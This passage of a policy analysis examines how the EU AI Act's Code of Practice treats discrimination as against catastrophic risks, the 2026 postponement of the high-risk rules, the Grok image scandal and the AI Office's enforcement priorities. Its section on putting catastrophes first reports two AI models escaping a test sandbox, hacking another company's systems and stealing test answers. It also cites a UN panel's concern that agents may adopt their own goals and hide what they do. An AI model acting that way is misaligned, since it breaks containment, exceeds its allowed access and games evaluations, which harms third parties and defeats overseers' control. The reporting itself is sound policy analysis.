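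Civil society groups supported them in a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They argued that the third draft let companies choose which risks to assess instead of requiring them to search for risks, and that outside evaluators would examine only the chosen ones. They also criticised the chairs for wanting to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The groups noted that Meta's and Google's frameworks leave out bias and discrimination. If existing company practice determines the list, companies largely decide which risks the law covers.

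The signatories included rights organisations such as ARTICLE 19, as well as The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work on catastrophic risks from AI. Campaigners were therefore less divided than Fenner had found them during the negotiations on the Act. They could ask for discrimination to return to the list without asking for biological weapons to be removed.

The groups feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code" so more companies would sign. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant in a drafting workshop spoke of reducing the requirements so Europe would not miss out on AI innovations. Such pressure is plausible, but it does not show that the chairs' legal argument was a pretext.

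Industry was also divided over the new list. In its *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, welcomed the plan to update the Code regularly because this would let companies concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of predicting technology years ahead. But it objected to the main list of risks, as it had since the first draft, and its complaint resembled CDT Europe's.

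### Two risks under the final Code

When a company is about to release a frontier model, Measure 2.1 of the final Code treats the risk that the model could help someone make a biological weapon differently from the risk that it could give biased scores to job applicants.

The company must assess the biological risk even if it considers that risk unlikely, because Appendix 1.4 names it as one of the four "specified systemic risks".

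To decide whether biased hiring is a systemic risk, the company first lists the risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. It bases the list on the types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which include risks to fundamental rights (ALLAI, 2025). Signatories must draw on the appendix's examples, which include non-discrimination, so the company can hardly leave discrimination off the list. It then checks the risk against the three "essential characteristics" in Appendix 1.2.1, which repeat the definition in Article 3(65).

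The hiring risk easily meets the requirement that its impact can spread at scale, because recruitment firms can build many products on one model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market. Lost jobs are an economic harm, but Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, warn that the market impact of discrimination may be "indirect or diffuse". They would read "market" broadly because EU law made fundamental rights part of how the market works.

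The remaining requirement is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The company can point out that older and smaller models also score women lower, conclude that the risk is not systemic and end its assessment there. It must keep a record of its key decisions in case the AI Office asks for it.

A great deal of work depends on this conclusion. For every systemic risk that it identifies, the company must:

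- develop scenarios of how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2)
- gather information, evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model after release (Measures 3.1 to 3.5)
- set criteria for an acceptable level of risk, with a safety margin (Measure 4.1), and proceed only if the model meets them
- have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than a model already treated as safe, or an early search finds no suitable evaluators (Appendix 3.5)

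For biological weapons, the acceptance criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, at least one of which the model has not reached. If tiers do not suit the risk of biased hiring, the company could use another criterion, such as a maximum gap between the scores of equally qualified men and women. If the company decides that the hiring risk is not systemic, the Code requires none of these steps for that risk. But Article 55 still applies, so the AI Office or a court could reject the company's conclusion.

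Hacker and colleagues compare three ways to read "specific". If a whole category of risk had to be unique to the most advanced models, the test would exclude even biological weapons and cyberattacks, because older models pose some risk there too. If the risk only had to come from an ability that the most advanced models have, such as writing text, large-scale discrimination could qualify. They would prefer a definition this open, but conclude that it does not fit the Act or the AI Office's guidelines. They settle on a third reading, that the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

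Under that reading, bias is not systemic if an old and a new model each wrongly mark down 5 women in 100, however many employers use the new model, but it might be if the new model marks down 10. The finding that covert dialect prejudice grows with model size is therefore more useful to CDT Europe than the mention of bias in recital 110. A company that found the same pattern in its own model would have trouble dismissing it.

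Hacker and colleagues blame the Act for much of this difficulty. A model can lose its systemic-risk status when newer models overtake it, even if people keep using it and its risks stay the same. They would instead define systemic risk without reference to how advanced a model is, and decide separately which companies should have extra duties. They warn that errors in one widely used model can spread across hiring, lending and content moderation. A woman rejected by one employer's biased software can apply elsewhere, but she may meet the same bias there if most employers rely on the same model.

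### Where rights remain

The final text gives fundamental rights more weight than the third draft did. It requires signatories to compile a list of possible further risks, whereas the March draft only required them to take the secondary list into account "as appropriate". In Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk, the chairs added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". They kept "discriminatory bias" among the propensities and gave disregard for fundamental rights as an example of misalignment with human values. "Misalignment" is a term from AI safety research, so the Code comes close to treating disregard for rights as a safety problem. But a source of risk triggers the duties only if the company concludes that it creates a systemic risk.

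Harmful manipulation is the only one of the four specified risks whose description mentions fundamental rights. It covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, including "exploitation based on protected characteristics", such as religion or ethnicity. This would include a model that could target members of a religious minority with false messages to keep them from voting, but not one that scores applicants from that minority lower, because that bias involves no strategy to influence anyone.

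Companies must also report rights breaches as serious incidents, whether or not they assessed the risk before release. They have 15 days to file an initial report after learning of their model's involvement, compared with two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. They must consider past incidents when they next list possible risks, so discrimination could enter the assessment after it has harmed people, if somebody notices it.

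According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and Michael McNamara, another member of the European Parliament, welcomed the final text as a "compromise" and a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would be implemented. Hacker and colleagues also call it a compromise, but doubt that companies and the AI Office will in practice consider risks outside the four mandatory ones. The chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" but considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, with input from independent experts.

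## Enforcement in 2026 and the postponement of the rights rules

When the Code's chairs took discrimination off the mandatory list, they counted on other laws to deal with it. For hiring software, the most important of these was the AI Act's own set of duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed the main high-risk duties. The AI Office still gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, as planned.

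| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers over those providers; enforcement of the Act's bans; most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
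| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring, including the fundamental rights impact assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

If a company released a frontier model in September 2025, the AI Office can therefore already demand documents, test the model, order changes and, in serious cases, request that the company withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", so it may not use its formal powers often at first.

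The seller of a CV-screening tool has no duty under the Act to check the tool for bias until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. A city council that uses the tool can also wait until then to assess its effects on fundamental rights.

### The reasons for the delay and its effects

The legislators explained in the recitals that the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national authorities that would supervise them were late. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which carries the Parliament's announcement of the deal in May, gives the same reason. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, cites a European Parliament briefing according to which only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline had been August 2025. Since the Act sets no threshold for acceptable bias, a company without a standard would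 also have had to guess which test would satisfy an inspector.

The recitals add that the changes do not reduce the level of protection. The duties do require as much as before, but a woman who applies for a job in early 2027 will not have the protection they were meant to provide. National governments were late in setting up their authorities, and they also helped decide, through the Council, to postpone the rules.

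Some products may be exempt from the high-risk duties even after those duties begin. Under Article 111 of the Act, the duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. The amendments specify that having one unit on the market by then is enough to qualify. A company that sells its first copy of a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers indefinitely. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance deadline, 2 August 2030.

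The original Act contained this exemption too, but the postponement extends it to products released over 16 more months. The exemption's effect will depend on what counts as a significant change. A provider that replaces the language model inside its tool would probably lose the exemption, while one that only fixes errors might keep it.

The delay also affects physical safety. The rules for AI in medical devices, for example, will not apply until August 2028. The legislators postponed the rules for systems and left those for models in place, so they did not simply choose safety over rights. But medical devices were subject to safety checks long before the AI Act, and those checks continue. Hiring software had no comparable checks, so the delay leaves a larger gap in protection there.

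### What this does to the argument about other laws

The chairs' legal argument still holds, because the definition of systemic risk still refers to high-impact capabilities, and changing dates elsewhere in the Act does not make ordinary bias specific to the most advanced models. Equality and data protection law also still bind employers.

The chairs' practical argument is weaker now than in March 2025. The high-risk duties were then 17 months away, and the chairs could reasonably expect them to begin while companies were still getting used to the Code. Now a model provider can decide that hiring bias is not a systemic risk, and the company that builds a hiring tool on the model has no duty under the Act to check for it. A rejected applicant can still sue, but the technical documentation and logs that might help her prove her case may not exist.

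Much of the effect of two of the amendments depends on the postponed duties. The first lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias before they have any duty to look for it. The second clarifies how national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can obtain a company's documentation through the market surveillance authority. These bodies can obtain only documents that exist, and the provider of a hiring tool, for example, does not yet have to write the most useful ones.

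### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The social network X has offered it since 2024 for producing text and images, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Around the turn of 2026, people used it to make sexualised images of women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that three million such images were made within days (LexisNexis, 2026). The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives a figure of at least 1.8 million images of women in nine days, which it attributes to the same group and the New York Times. Both figures are estimates, and they do not cover the same people.

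The case is a good test of the Code because xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission's list of signatories. That chapter mentions non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but only among the examples that companies must draw on when they list possible risks. Non-discrimination has the same status. A signatory would next ask whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The signatory could conclude that it is not, because far simpler "nudification" apps do much the same thing, and assess the risk no further. Grok was worse than those apps largely because X had made it available to so many people.

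The AI Office could not have challenged such an answer in January because it had no enforcement powers yet. The Commission used the Digital Services Act instead. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 26 January, announced a formal investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised" and had exposed people in the EU to serious harm. It is also examining whether X sent it a risk report before introducing Grok's new functions, which the law requires when new functions critically affect a platform's risks.

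The Digital Services Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but with a different meaning. Its systemic-risk duties apply to platforms because they are very large, whether or not their technology is advanced. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) traces these duties to Articles 34 and 35. The Commission's investigation of Grok covers illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being. The Commission does not have to show that only a frontier model could have caused these harms.

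This supports the chairs' view that another law can suit a rights problem better, but it also shows the limits of that view. The Digital Services Act applied to Grok because X has an enormous audience, and the Act's risk duties would not apply to a small app that produced the same pictures. Since 2 December 2026, a new prohibition in Article 5 of the AI Act has filled that gap.

The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not consented. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system made to produce such material. A provider also breaks it if a system's design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent it. The recitals' examples of these measures include refusal training and output filters. A user breaks the ban only by deliberately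 trying to make the material.

The legislators justified the ban by pointing to the harm to dignity, privacy and the rights of the child, and they also cited the Charter's articles on non-discrimination and on equality between women and men. They called the technical means of preventing that harm "safety measures", which comes closer to treating a rights violation as a safety failure than the duties on hiring tools do. Elsewhere in the same regulation, however, they kept the usual formula that lists health, safety and fundamental rights separately.

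The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office enforces the Act's bans for AI systems built into very large platforms. The AI Office, which is also responsible for frontier models, will therefore have to ensure that Grok on X complies with the new ban.

### Which risks the AI Office will pursue

The AI Office cannot pursue every risk at once, and people outside it have begun to ask which risks it will put first. In a March comment piece for the regulatory news service MLex, *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that many officials in the office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and is partly longtermist. Bertuzzi contrasted the movement with an AI ethics tradition based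 on human rights and argued that the unit's catastrophe-focused agenda is gaining influence.

An official's links to a movement do not show what they think about bias, let alone how they would decide a case. Better evidence would be the office's conduct, such as which risks it asks companies about and whether it ever rejects a company's conclusion that discrimination is not systemic. The Code may also explain a focus on catastrophes, because it sets four risks that every signatory must assess. Even an official who cared mainly about discrimination would have to spend much of their time on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

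The Commission's public language is broader than the Code's list. Its August announcement named threats to fundamental rights as a fifth example of the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. Fortune (2026) quoted the same five on 31 July. An announcement cannot add a risk to the Code, but the Commission would find it awkward to argue later that systemic risk excludes threats to rights. The chairs had asked the Commission to say that it would enforce only for risks specific to the frontier, and it did not say so in the announcement.

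According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office as a whole has 145 staff in six teams. On 18 May five members of the European Parliament from several political groups, including Brando Benifei, warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The legislators responded in the Digital Omnibus with a recital asking for adequate funding and enough permanent expert staff. They also gave the office more work, including supervising AI systems built on a model from the provider's own corporate group.

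### The case for putting catastrophes first

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment. The Next Web reports that they used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face's live systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said "we got lucky this time" and called the incident a warning about two of the Code's four risks, cyber offence and loss of control.

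A UN body reached a similar view in September. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) identifies three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: an AI agent has a goal its developers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevents this. All three were present in the summer's incident. The panel saw an immediate lesson in neglected cybersecurity, but was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also helped chair the drafting of the Code, so the panel and the Code are not wholly independent.

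Touzet told Tech Policy Press that, because the office is small, it should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps beginning with cyber risks. She added that it should not neglect biological weapons or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning of them. A regulator that waits for proof may act too late to prevent irreversible harm. An open letter in July, signed by think tanks, members of parliament and dozens of AI experts, likewise urged the office to use its powers as soon as concerns arise.

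The Grok case makes it harder to treat rights as the lesser concern. The images have already harmed many people, whereas the gravest fears about the Hugging Face breach concern what a more capable agent might do next time. Defenders of Touzet's position can reply that the Digital Services Act already gave the Commission a way to act on Grok, while no other EU body has the job of testing frontier models for loss of control. This is a good reason for 36 specialists in model evaluation to focus on such tests. It is a weaker reason for the EU as a whole to put catastrophes first, because someone else must then protect rights, and the high-risk rules for hiring do not yet apply.

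The two causes also share supporters. Benifei, the first signatory of the 2025 letter that defended rights in the Code, was among those who complained most sharply about the July breach. He said Brussels had "learned of it from a corporate blog".

### The advisers' statement and the rights questionnaire

On 16 November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its advisory group on ethics published a joint statement on AI. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) notes that the Commission called this unusual. The two groups want the EU to keep its rules strong, match the pace of AI development to the danger, build its own capacity to evaluate models and set up a system for learning from failures.

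The abstract of the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* calls safety and security "absolute prerequisites for AI development and deployment". It lists fundamental rights later, with security, democratic accountability and human agency, among the things that responsible innovation must always safeguard. Safety is thus a precondition for AI, while rights are one of several values to protect. The difference may be only one of style, since the advisers also want full enforcement of the AI Act, which covers both. But the paper's full title mentions safety, security and human agency, and not rights.

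In the abstract, the advisers call for stronger testing and oversight of deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The last two descriptions fit an AI agent better than a hiring tool, although the Act's definition of "high-risk" includes hiring. The advisers also recommend against compromising existing legislation, part of which the EU had postponed four months earlier.

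The original AI Act also requires the AI Office to develop a template for a questionnaire, with an automated tool, to help public bodies and other deployers carry out their fundamental rights impact assessments "in a simplified manner". The provision sets no deadline. The Digital Omnibus also lets a deployer that has already assessed a system under data protection law refer to that assessment or copy the relevant parts.

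This will spare a city council some duplicate work, since a data protection assessment also considers risks to people's rights. But a council that has checked how its CV-screening software stores and shares personal data may not have checked whether the software scores women lower than equally qualified men. If the template includes a specific question about that comparison, the council cannot answer it by copying a passage about data security.
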